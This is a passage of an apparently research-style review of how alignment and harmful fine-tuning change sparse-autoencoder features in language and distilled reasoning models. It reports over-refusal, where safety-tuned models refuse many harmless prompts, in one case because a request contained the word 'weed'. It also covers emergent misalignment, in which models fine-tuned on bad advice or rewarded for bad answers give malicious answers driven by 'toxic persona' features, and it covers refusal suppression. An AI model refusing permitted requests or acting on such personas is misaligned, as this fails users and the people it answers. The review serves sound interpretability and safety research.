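They also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B during step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though the average answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens. They take this as evidence that long answers are not enough for accuracy without the features. However, the model's answers on GPQA averaged 510 tokens and varied very little, which suggests a limit of about 512 tokens. If GSM8K had the same limit, it may have cut off many answers from the suppressed model before they reached a result. Such a limit can't explain the fall from 98.8% to 62.8% on a set of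 logic puzzles, where suppression shortened the answers. Suppressing 25 equally active features chosen at random would show whether that loss is specific to the original 25.

### A checklist for labelling a feature

The first two tests need only existing text, so it makes sense to run them before the more expensive ones.

1. Word insertion. Insert the feature's strongest words into text without reasoning, and unrelated words into copies of the same text. The label fails if the feature's own words reproduce most of the contrast between reasoning and other text, and the unrelated words do not.

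2. Paraphrase. Rewrite reasoning passages without the typical words, and have someone who can't see the feature's strength confirm that the steps are still there. The label fails if the activity disappears with the words. The reverse test keeps the word and changes its purpose. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" before the model's probability for its answer jumps, where it usually reconsiders, from later uses, where it usually double-checks. A feature that is equally active on both is not specific to reconsidering.

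3. Ablation against random features of equal strength. Set the feature to zero and compare the damage with that from random features that remove as much activation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches groups by adding random features until their combined contribution has the same length. The label fails if the random group does similar damage. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), removing 26 features linked to self-correction lowered its rate in Llama-3.3-70B from 3.8% to 2.8%, while matched random features raised it slightly, to 4.2%. But word features can pass this test too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that removing features for single tokens did more damage than removing random features of similar strength. Features for the same words therefore make a useful second control,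 and the label also fails if removing them has the same effect.

4. Steering. Strengthen and weaken the feature, then do the same with a random direction of equal length. Random directions can be harmful: when Venhoff and colleagues substituted them for their learned vectors, the share of the accuracy gap recovered fell from about 77% to below zero. As a further control, raise the probability of the feature's typical words directly. The label fails if either control changes the reasoning as much as the feature does, or if steering changes only the number of such words.

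5. Accuracy, measured separately from length. Penalising words such as "wait" and "hmm" in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) saved about 1,000 tokens per answer and left accuracy on MATH-500 almost unchanged, so a shorter answer doesn't imply worse reasoning. Length can also distort accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) counts any answer that reaches the token limit as wrong, a common rule under which a feature that only makes answers longer appears to harm reasoning. Researchers should therefore report the share of unfinished answers and compare accuracy at similar lengths. If the difference in accuracy then disappears, the feature may still represent checking, but the claim that it helps the model solve problems fails.

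## What alignment changes in the features

Most evidence about how alignment changes features comes from ordinary chat models, not distilled reasoning models. A distilled model may react differently because it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and alignment can change the reasoning, the answer or both. In chat models, fine-tuning on harmful examples clearly strengthens existing features. There is weaker evidence that refusal and preference training also reuse existing features.

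### Rebuilding the refusal direction from old features

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin and colleagues asked whether refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B comes from features that the pretrained model already had. Refusal is a convenient test case because earlier work had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls it. They computed this direction at layer 15, at the last token before the model's answer:

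r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

They then passed both models' activations through the SAE trained on the pretrained model. For each model, they picked the features whose average strength rose most from harmless to harmful requests. They then looked for the weighted sum of those features' directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the chat model's r.

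With 64 features picked in the chat model, the best sum had a cosine of 0.51 with r, compared with 0.34 for 64 features picked in the pretrained model. The two groups shared only five features. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training makes a different group of existing features respond to harmful requests.

A cosine of 0.51 leaves most of the direction unexplained. The square of the cosine gives the share of r's squared length that the sum explains, which is 26% for the chat model's features and 12% for the pretrained model's. The 12% may not be far above chance. With no negative weights, 64 random directions would reach a cosine of about 0.12 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, or about 0.28 if most of the variation lies in 400 dimensions. The chat model's 0.51 is well above both.

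The missing 74% could be a new direction that the old dictionary lacks, but the method would leave part of r uncovered even without one. The cosine was still rising when the number of features doubled from 32 to 64, so more features would have covered more of r. The method also leaves out every feature that is weaker on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A feature with an average strength of 3 on harmless requests and 1 on harmful ones contributes −2 times its direction to r, and a sum without negative weights can't include it. Finally, the SAE was trained on web text. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on a pretrained model with chat-focused data could approximate refusal directions.

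A more direct test would use all the features with their own changes in strength. An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, and the SAE's constant cancels in the subtraction, so

r = Σᵢ (average hᵢ on harmful − average hᵢ on harmless) wᵢ + (average error on harmful − average error on harmless).

If the last term is short, the old dictionary represents the refusal direction. If it is long, and much longer than in the pretrained model, alignment has probably added something the dictionary doesn't represent. Galichin and colleagues don't report this term, although they had all the data needed to compute it.

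The small overlap of five features may also partly reflect the prompt format, which could have changed how some features ranked. The chat model received each request inside its chat template, while the pretrained model received the plain request followed by a line break. Running both models on both formats would separate the effect of format from that of training. A feature outside the pretrained model's top 64 may also still have been active there, since it could have ranked 65th.

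The interventions show that the chosen features affect refusal. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features stopped most of the chat model's refusals, and adding it made the model refuse many harmless requests. The direction built from the pretrained model's features had much less effect.

However, to refuse, a model must at least recognise that a request is harmful and then respond with a refusal. The features that detect harm may predate alignment, and alignment may have added a new direction that turns recognition into refusal. In that case, removing the old features would still stop the refusals, and adding them would still cause some. The experiments can't rule this out because they changed only the chat model's activations. Steering the pretrained model with the old features would help test it. If the pretrained model did not start refusing, refusal would resemble the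 backtracking that Ward and colleagues studied, where the pretrained model had the direction but not the mechanism that responds to it.

The refusal study therefore supports the view that alignment partly reuses existing features, but it doesn't rule out new ones. Galichin and colleagues cite a crosscoder study that found new features for apologies and a study of activation differences that found new features for refusal. Those results don't settle the question either, because both methods can make an old feature look new when it becomes active in new contexts.

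### Six methods of preference training

Preference training covers several algorithms, and they may not affect features in the same way. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six of them:

- PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.
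- DPO and SimPO learn directly from pairs of answers. DPO measures progress against a frozen copy of the parent, while SimPO needs no copy.
- ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers with a penalty that makes the rejected ones less likely.
- KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

The parent models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. They had already been trained for chat, and some may also have learned from other models' reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of additional alignment. Sinha and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention weights, so the MLPs were unchanged.

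They conclude that PPO and SimPO largely preserve the parent model's features, DPO rotates them, ORPO weakens them, and KTO and GRPO make preferred answers easier to tell from rejected ones. They also found that the effects depended on the model family. They followed one feature in each model, and ORPO sharply weakened it in Llama and Qwen3 but not in SmolLM3.

As described, the SAE part of the study can't support these conclusions. The stated 200,000 training tokens, in batches of 2,048, make about 98 updates, so training would have ended before the learning rate finished its planned 100-update rise. The dictionary is described as having 4,096 features, yet the paper tracks features numbered 15132 in Llama, 6910 in Qwen3 and 10154 in SmolLM3. It also reports that ORPO lowered a feature's median strength by 400%, which is impossible for a quantity that can't be negative. These may be mistakes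 in the description rather than the experiment, but they leave it unclear which SAEs produced the results.

The study's own figures also contradict Sinha and colleagues' claim that alignment consistently makes activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct. In Llama, the explained variance was 93.3% for the parent and 70.5% after KTO, but the parent's SAE was at layer 11 and the KTO model's was at layer 24. Where the parent and an aligned model had SAEs at the same layer, the explained variance differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. In Qwen3, the SAEs for four of the five aligned models explained more variance than the parent's.

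The crosscoders behind the rotation claim are hardly more reliable. Between 94% and 97% of their features were dead, which leaves fewer than 1,200 live features in each. The labelling rule uses the aligned model's share of the two decoder lengths, which is 0.5 when the lengths are equal. In 17 of the 18 runs, 0.5 was also the cutoff above which a feature counted as "aligned-only", so a feature with length 1.00 in the parent and 1.01 in the aligned model would count as absent from the parent. In the same 17 runs, the lower limit for unchanged shared features was higher than the upper limit, so no feature could qualify. The remaining run, ORPO on Llama, used a cutoff of 0.78, so its counts can't be compared with the others.

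Two sets of measurements remain without the SAEs and crosscoders. Sinha and colleagues took the activation at the last token of a preferred and a rejected answer, subtracted one from the other, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell which answer was preferred. They also scored each model on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that another language model grades out of 10. The table gives the probe's accuracy at its best layer, with the MT-Bench score in brackets:

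| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 84.4% (6.33) | 89.0% (7.35) | 76.6% (4.84) |
| PPO | 84.7% (6.23) | 89.0% (7.37) | 76.6% (4.94) |
| SimPO | 84.6% (6.62) | 89.1% (7.33) | 76.6% (4.59) |
| DPO | 80.3% (6.45) | 84.7% (7.39) | 76.7% (4.70) |
| ORPO | 78.6% (2.12) | 85.4% (5.41) | 76.9% (4.70) |
| GRPO | 94.6% (6.36) | 94.8% (7.35) | 81.8% (4.69) |
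| KTO | 95.8% (6.31) | 97.0% (7.28) | 92.2% (4.70) |

The effect of alignment still depends on the model family. DPO and ORPO lowered the probe's accuracy by about four to six percentage points in Llama and Qwen3 but not in SmolLM3. The measured differences between methods also hold, although the algorithms may not have caused them.

ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, with the same number of examples per update. The MT-Bench scores show that ORPO training badly damaged Llama and Qwen3. A weaker feature in a damaged model is weak evidence of what ORPO would do at a suitable learning rate. PPO and SimPO have the opposite problem, because a model that training has barely changed will also keep its original features. Reporting how far the weights moved, or how much more often the model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one, would show whether the features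 survived substantial training or the model had barely changed.

The large gains from KTO also need checking. Each method's probe used data from the matching version of the preference dataset. KTO's version lists answers one at a time, so its probe may not have had the same task as the others. Sinha and colleagues attribute the gain to KTO's heavier penalty for bad answers, but their listed settings weight good and bad answers equally. The better separation also did not lead to better MT-Bench scores.

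A probe tests whether a linear classifier can read some information from the activations. It can't show whether a feature rotated, weakened or appeared, because a new probe can find the information wherever it is now represented. In Llama, the best layer for probing moved from 11 in the parent model to 24 after KTO. The study still provides evidence that the effect of preference training varies with the method, its settings and the parent model, but it doesn't reliably show what happened to individual features.

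### Refusal training in Gemma 3 1B

A single frozen SAE avoids some of these problems. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B each learned one task, and one of the tasks was to refuse harmful requests. After each run, the paper compared the model with its parent on 100 held-out examples of the same task (13 for tool calls). The table gives the average cosine between the activations before and after training, and between the lists of feature strengths:

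| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Tool calls (50 training examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

In all four tasks, the feature strengths diverged more than the activations did. Some of this gap could come from small changes that push JumpReLU features across their thresholds. Suppose some features switch off, others with the same total squared strength switch on, and the rest stay the same. The cosine is then 1 minus the share of squared strength held by the features that switched off. For threshold crossings alone to produce the refusal cosine of 0.707, features near their thresholds would have to hold 29% of the squared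 strength. The sentence task's cosine of 0.557 would require 44%, which seems high because strong features count most in a squared total and may lie far above their thresholds. Threshold crossings could therefore explain much of the drop for refusal, but probably not all of the drop for the sentence task.

The tool-call results are also evidence that the encoder does not enlarge every change equally. At layer 22, learning tool calls moved the activations slightly more than learning to refuse did, but changed the features much less. The direction of the change may therefore matter as well as its size. But the paper measured each task on its own text, so the difference may instead arise because the SAE has more features near their thresholds on harmful requests than on tool calls.

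The paper shifts the parent model's activations along the main directions in which training moved them and counts the features that switch on or off. It would be easy to add the missing control, which is to repeat the test with equally small shifts unrelated to the task. Without it, the encoder's sensitivity remains a plausible explanation for a large part of the divergence after refusal training.

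The paper also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers. It counts 30 "flipped" features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But these totals only reflect the number of directions of change that flip unusually many features, because the paper lists exactly ten features for each one. There were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines in the table are evidence against the claim, since they show that refusal training changed the features more at layer 22 than at layer 7. At layer 7, it changed them slightly less than the mathematics and sentence tasks did.

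### Harmful training and persona features

The clearest evidence for reuse comes from training that undoes alignment. When developers fine-tune a chat model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, it can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the pretrained model, then applied it to the chat model before and after harmful fine-tuning. This design resembles following a model from pretraining through distillation to alignment, because an SAE trained on the first model is used to describe the two later ones.

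Wang and colleagues ran both chat models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength had increased most. They then added each feature's direction to the original chat model's activations and graded the answers. Ten features stood out because strengthening any of them in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening them in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. They interpret these as "misaligned persona" features, which represent kinds of characters. The one with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

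A frozen SAE can find only directions already in its dictionary, so the search could not have found a new one. The steering result is still strong evidence for reuse. The original chat model misbehaved as soon as the researchers strengthened the old direction, with no further training, so it must already have had the later computation that turns this direction into bad answers. The refusal study includes no such test on the parent model, and in Ward and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the direction in the pretrained model did not produce the behavior they were studying.

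Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. The persona features are therefore unlikely to be a by-product of learning to refuse. The team also used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a persona, such as a "bad boy". A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a full example answer. The team suggests that it can still produce broad misalignment because the model already has a representation of misalignment.

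In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partly replicated the result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and found old features for villains, sarcasm and psychological manipulation among the 200 that had changed most. Setting ten selected features in one layer to zero made misaligned answers much rarer but did not eliminate them. The remaining misalignment could come from other old features, from other layers or from something new.

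They also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, which strengthened many of the same features. The increase was smaller than with bad advice but large enough to surprise them. One tentative explanation is that chat training strongly suppresses these features and any later fine-tuning weakens the suppression. A researcher who compared only the parent with the misaligned model would have attributed the whole increase to the bad advice. A study of alignment needs the same kind of control, a model trained further on similar text that contains no preference or safety signal.

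Two of their checks are useful for such a study. Across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, 145 of the 200 most changed features were the same in Llama, and 158 in Qwen. The SAE's training text had a larger effect. An SAE trained only on pretraining text yielded far fewer features related to misalignment than SAEs trained with chat data. This fits the finding that an SAE trained on web text reconstructs the refusal direction poorly.

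### Large changes are not always important ones

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) controlled for the effects of further training. For each of four open models, they fine-tuned one copy on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field (medicine, law or security). They then subtracted the second copy's average feature strengths from the first's to cancel out changes due only to the field.

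Only 7–27% of the features changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. In all four models, features for attempts to bypass restrictions, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger. Features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. However, most of the 200 features with the largest changes in each direction had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens.

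Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidate features per model by their descriptions and tested them by steering the copy trained on good advice. About a fifth of them caused misaligned answers. The most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the harmful fine-tuning. The size of a feature's change did not predict how strongly it affected the answers.

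They also ran a control that many steering studies lack, steering three of the models with 50 random features drawn from the same 200 that had changed most. At the best strength that kept the answers coherent, random features produced misalignment in 0.06–0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected features. The effect therefore depends on what the feature represents.

Weakening the features that cause misalignment brought some of the misaligned models close to their original behaviour. Strengthening features that had become weaker, such as those for the assistant's role, worked about as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* similarly reports that restoring features for answering questions and giving advice made a misaligned model behave better, although many of these features had little power to cause misalignment. They seem to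 protect against misalignment, while the persona features drive it. Alignment could therefore work by strengthening protective features, weakening harmful ones, or both, so a search limited to features that became stronger would miss any that became weaker.

If the size of a change is a poor guide, researchers need another way to choose features for the expensive steering tests. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. They use the same kind of approximation with gradients that Troitskii and colleagues applied to the word "wait":

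contribution of feature i ≈ −(g · wᵢ) × ((z − z̄) · wᵢ),

where g is the gradient of the loss on that answer and z̄ is the average activation over many prompts. Suppose the activation exceeds its average by 3 along feature A and by 0.5 along feature B, and the gradient is −0.01 along A and −0.4 along B. The contributions are 0.03 and 0.2, so B matters more although the activation moved much further along A.

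Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt from the same model, and calculated the difference in how much each feature contributed to the two answers. They averaged this difference over 35 pairs of answers and kept the 100 highest-ranking features. This set contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the set of 100 features whose strength changed most. The same was true for a model that agreed too readily with its users' beliefs.

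The same feature ranked first for both behaviours. It was active on heated political writing, and strengthening it made the answers provocative and extreme. Someone who studied only the misaligned model might have labelled it a misalignment feature, and someone who studied only the agreeable model might have labelled it a flattery feature, but both labels would have been too narrow.

This method should help more with ordinary alignment than with narrow harmful training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the change in a feature's strength to be an even poorer guide when fine-tuning teaches many behaviours at once, as preference training does. Most of the features that change may then reflect tone, format or length, and very few of those that change most could affect whether the model refuses a harmful request.

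## Comparing a distilled reasoning model before and after alignment

No published study appears to compare SAE features in a distilled reasoning model before and after alignment, although suitable models exist. Researchers have released safety-tuned versions of DeepSeek-AI's distilled models, including RealSafe-R1 and SafeChain, and have built other safety training sets, such as STAR-1. Work on these models measures refusals and accuracy and uses simple probes, but it does not examine SAE features.

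Several studies come close to comparing a distilled reasoning model's features before and after alignment. Baek and Tegmark compared distilled models with their pretrained parents but did not include aligned versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken included a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, in their work on crosscoders and found features for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but they compared models with different architectures. Sinha and colleagues followed one feature through preference training, using the SAE of the model they started from, but they did not start from DeepSeek-AI's distilled models. The rest of this section therefore combines behavioural evidence about aligned reasoning models, predictions about their features, and a worked comparison with invented numbers.

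### Why distilled models refuse so little

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions to three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The model s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to 50.7% and LIMO-32B to 29.5%, compared with 16.7% for the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct.

Huang and colleagues treat the chat model as the parent of all three, so the increase looks like the result of distillation undoing refusal training. That explanation is doubtful for the DeepSeek model, because DeepSeek-AI lists the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B as its parent. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) similarly lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the parent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while DeepSeek-AI lists the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. A pretrained model has had little refusal training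 for distillation to undo, so these distilled models may refuse rarely because they were never trained to refuse more often.

Long reasoning alone does not explain the problem either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and concluded that further training and distillation may systematically weaken safety, but the three safest were all reasoning models.

These results suggest that alignment after distillation should mostly restore old refusal features if the parent was a chat model, but is more likely to need something new if the parent was a pretrained model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B probably lies in between, since it already refuses about a quarter of the unsafe prompts in one standard test.

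### What safety training costs

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety alignment. If performance stays the same or improves, the tax is zero.

Huang and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning their three models on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions. In DirectRefusal, every answer contains the same short piece of thinking and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the answers contain long reasoning written by a distilled model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on the science questions of GPQA, with the share of harmful answers in brackets:

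| Training | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% (60.4%) | 55.6% (50.7%) | 49.5% (29.5%) |
| DirectRefusal | 35.4% (0.8%) | 40.4% (6.3%) | 34.9% (1.2%) |
| SafeChain | 51.5% (30.8%) | 54.6% (42.1%) | 41.4% (30.5%) |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left every model's accuracy at or below the chat model's 40.4%. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one percentage point, which is two questions if the test had the usual 198, but that model still answered 42% of the harmful questions. LIMO-32B lost eight points and became no safer.

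One reason DirectRefusal lowers accuracy so much may be that its short, fixed thinking teaches a model to stop thinking early, even on science questions. If so, a feature comparison on fixed text could show little change despite the 15-point drop in accuracy, because both models would be given the same long solution. Comparing the length of the models' own answers would help test this prediction.

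Other training data reduced reasoning ability much less. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer harmful requests and attempts to bypass safety rules, with an instruction to refuse when it noticed a clear risk. They kept the 15,000 answers that contained an explicit refusal and fine-tuned the distilled models on them. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with its parent and with a SafeChain version of the same model. The refusal rates come from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them.

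| Test | Distilled | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 91.3% | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 50.6% | 40.5% | 50.6% |
| GPQA accuracy | 46.5% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| LiveCodeBench accuracy (programming) | 33.1% | 31.9% | 30.1% |
| Unsafe prompts fully refused | 24.5% | 25.0% | 87.0% |
| Safe prompts fully refused | 6.8% | 0.4% | 35.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report that general performance did not get worse. Their average includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are truthful, on which the aligned model gained six points. Over the four tests in the table, the average fell from 55.4% to 54.6%.

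The larger drawback was an increase in refusals of safe prompts. The 8B model refused five times as many as before, and the 7B model's refusal rate rose from 8.4% to 88.8%, though Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight. They suggest that it may be due to the lack of harmless requests in the training data. Other methods have the same problem. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that safety training generally reduced successful attacks but increased unnecessary refusals. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained on STAR-1 refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

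RealSafe-R1 may have lost little reasoning ability for at least two reasons. Its learning rate was a tenth of that in *Safety Tax*, and its training answers came from DeepSeek-R1, whose family of models also wrote the distillation data. *ThinkSafe* (2026) supports the second explanation. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on safety answers from Qwen3-8B raised its safety score but lowered its reasoning score. Reasoning also got worse in every other case where a model was trained on another family's answers, although safety improved in only some of them. If the second explanation is right, safety data in the model's own style should change features mainly on harmful requests, while data from another family should also change them on ordinary reasoning text.

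Measurements of activation directions suggest that alignment would have only a small effect on reasoning. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computed one direction that separates refusal from compliance and another that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the two directions were slightly opposed in the middle and later layers, with an average cosine magnitude of about 0.13. Moving an activation one unit towards refusal would therefore move it only about 0.13 units away from correct reasoning. If the same holds for the 8B model, its features should change little on mathematics, though they will probably change somewhat.

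### Preference training after distillation

RealSafe-R1 was aligned with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training may change the features less, because many preference algorithms keep the new model close to a frozen copy of the model it started from. Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that this constraint makes it hard to teach a distilled model any behaviour that distillation made rare.

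Their argument is easiest to see in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the parent. With a penalty weight β, the best possible model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

parent's probability of y × exp(reward of y / β).

If β is 0.1 and a good answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0, training can multiply the odds of the good answer by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer that the parent model produces once in a million attempts would then appear at most about 2% of the time after alignment. The actual rate may be lower, because an answer that rare may never be sampled during training.

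DPO learns from pairs of answers. When training starts, the new model is identical to its parent, so the training signal is at half its maximum for every pair. Cha and Cho's claim that the signal vanishes if the parent gives the preferred answer a very low probability therefore can't be true at the start. The signal fades as the new model raises the preferred answer's probability above the parent's, which may leave the two answers with similar probabilities.

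Cha and Cho tested the idea on artificial data and the small SmolLM2 language models, where aligning before distilling gave better results than the reverse order. They did not test reasoning models. The problem may be minor for refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because the model already refuses a quarter of unsafe prompts, so refusal is far from rare. If the argument is right, preference training should produce fewer new features than supervised fine-tuning. A researcher who finds no new features should therefore check that the model learned the intended behaviour.

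### Refusal signals that fade at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied when a reasoning model becomes unlikely to refuse. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activation at the final token of 256 examples, some refusals and some normal answers. They then applied it to every token of a harmful request and the model's reasoning about it. The refusal score is the classifier's output, a probability.

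In poorly aligned models, including distilled ones, the score rose during the reasoning to about the level of well-aligned models and stayed there until the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning before answering. There it dropped sharply. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. The cliff was larger in deeper layers. When they cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often.

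They interpret the high score as an intention to refuse, but it may show only that the model recognises a harmful subject. The classifier was trained on refusals from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and normal answers from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful subjects as well as refusals. Training it on both refusals and answers to the same harmful requests would separate the effect of refusal from that of the subject.

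The interventions are stronger evidence that something suppresses refusal. An attention block has many heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens in its own way. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through the classifier and found a few heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the score. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%, although they warn that disabling many heads can also ruin the generated text.

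If the main problem is suppression, a little training should correct it. Yin and colleagues selected the 700 training examples with the largest gap between the highest refusal score and the final one. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, training on these lowered the success rate of direct harmful requests from 32.0% to 5.0%. Training on the full set of 40,000 examples lowered it to 2.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.7% with the small set and to 40.7% with the full one.

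Alignment should hardly change the features that detect harmful requests, because the distilled model already recognises such requests. The largest changes should come in the last few tokens of the reasoning, where refusal features should now stay active. Changes should also be larger in deeper layers, so an SAE trained on a middle layer could miss most of them.

### Choosing the models and the SAE

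DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and RealSafe-R1-8B are a suitable pair to compare because RealSafe-R1-8B, the aligned model, refuses many more harmful requests than the original model, and its mathematical accuracy is nearly unchanged. The 7B pair is less suitable because its aligned model refuses almost every XSTest prompt, safe or unsafe, so a feature for harm would be hard to distinguish from a feature for refusing everything.

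Two other safety-tuned versions of the 8B model would help interpret the feature changes. SafeChain hardly changed the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, so a feature that changed equally in SafeChain and RealSafe-R1 is unlikely to explain RealSafe-R1's new refusals. Testing the second model, from *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, could show whether a result also holds there.

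The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained a public set of SAEs for this distilled model. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, presents them on its *Llama Scope R1* page. The SAE at layer 15, halfway through the model's 32 layers, has 32,768 features and uses JumpReLU. Neuronpedia lists its training data as general web text from SlimPajama, but the SAE's folder name indicates 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning and no SlimPajama. The training data may therefore have included very few harmful requests.

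The SAE was trained on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, while reasoning can run to many thousands. The model card for OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* lists only the licence, so there is no published FVU or L0 to compare with. A researcher should first measure the SAE's error on the distilled model, then check whether it rises later in long texts.

A second test could use a different SAE. Neuronpedia also lists one at layer 23 whose folder name indicates equal amounts of general and mathematical text. It is better suited to detecting the refusal cliff. Chatbot conversations made up half the training text of the layer 19 SAE that Galichin and colleagues used for ReasonScore, so that text probably included more harmful requests. For smaller experiments, EleutherAI offers an SAE with about 65,000 features for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

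If none of these reconstructs harmful requests well, a researcher can train a new SAE. *Safety Dictionary Top-K* describes one trained on text that was half SlimPajama and half BeaverTails, a collection that includes harmful requests. Half of the activations came from a base model and half from its instruction-tuned version. For the transfer test here, though, the SAE should be trained only on the distilled model's activations, or it will already have learned what alignment added.

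### Preparing the text

The researcher must run both models on identical tokens, including the chat template. The comparison needs four kinds of text: ordinary web pages, mathematics problems with reasoning, harmful requests with reasoning and answers, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Without the harmless requests, the researcher could mistake a feature that activates on the word "weed" for one that detects harm. The harmful requests should not come from PKU-SafeRLHF or JailbreakV-28k, because RealSafe-R1 was trained on prompts from both.

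The comparison also depends on which model generates the responses. The distilled model often complies with harmful requests that the aligned model usually refuses. If the distilled model generates all the text, the aligned model is tested on compliant responses that it would seldom produce. Researchers should therefore generate half of the responses with each model, run both models on all of them, and report the results for each half separately.

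Each conversation needs separate scores for the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and the last few tokens of the reasoning. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens with similar variance and the FVU over the last five tokens of the reasoning rises from 0.24 to 0.64, the FVU over the whole conversation rises by only 0.002, too little to reveal the refusal cliff.

The markers at the start of the prompt also need to be scored separately. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, an exploratory project on the 1.5B distilled model, found that the first two markers activated features much more strongly than the other tokens did. The features became easier to interpret once the project left out the prompt.

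The comparison also needs a control model. The researcher fine-tunes another copy of the distilled model on 15,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to harmless requests. Training follows the RealSafe-R1 recipe of one pass through the data, with 128 examples per update (only about 117 updates) and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Changes that appear in both the control and the aligned model come from further training in general rather than from safety training.

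### Reconstruction errors in an invented example

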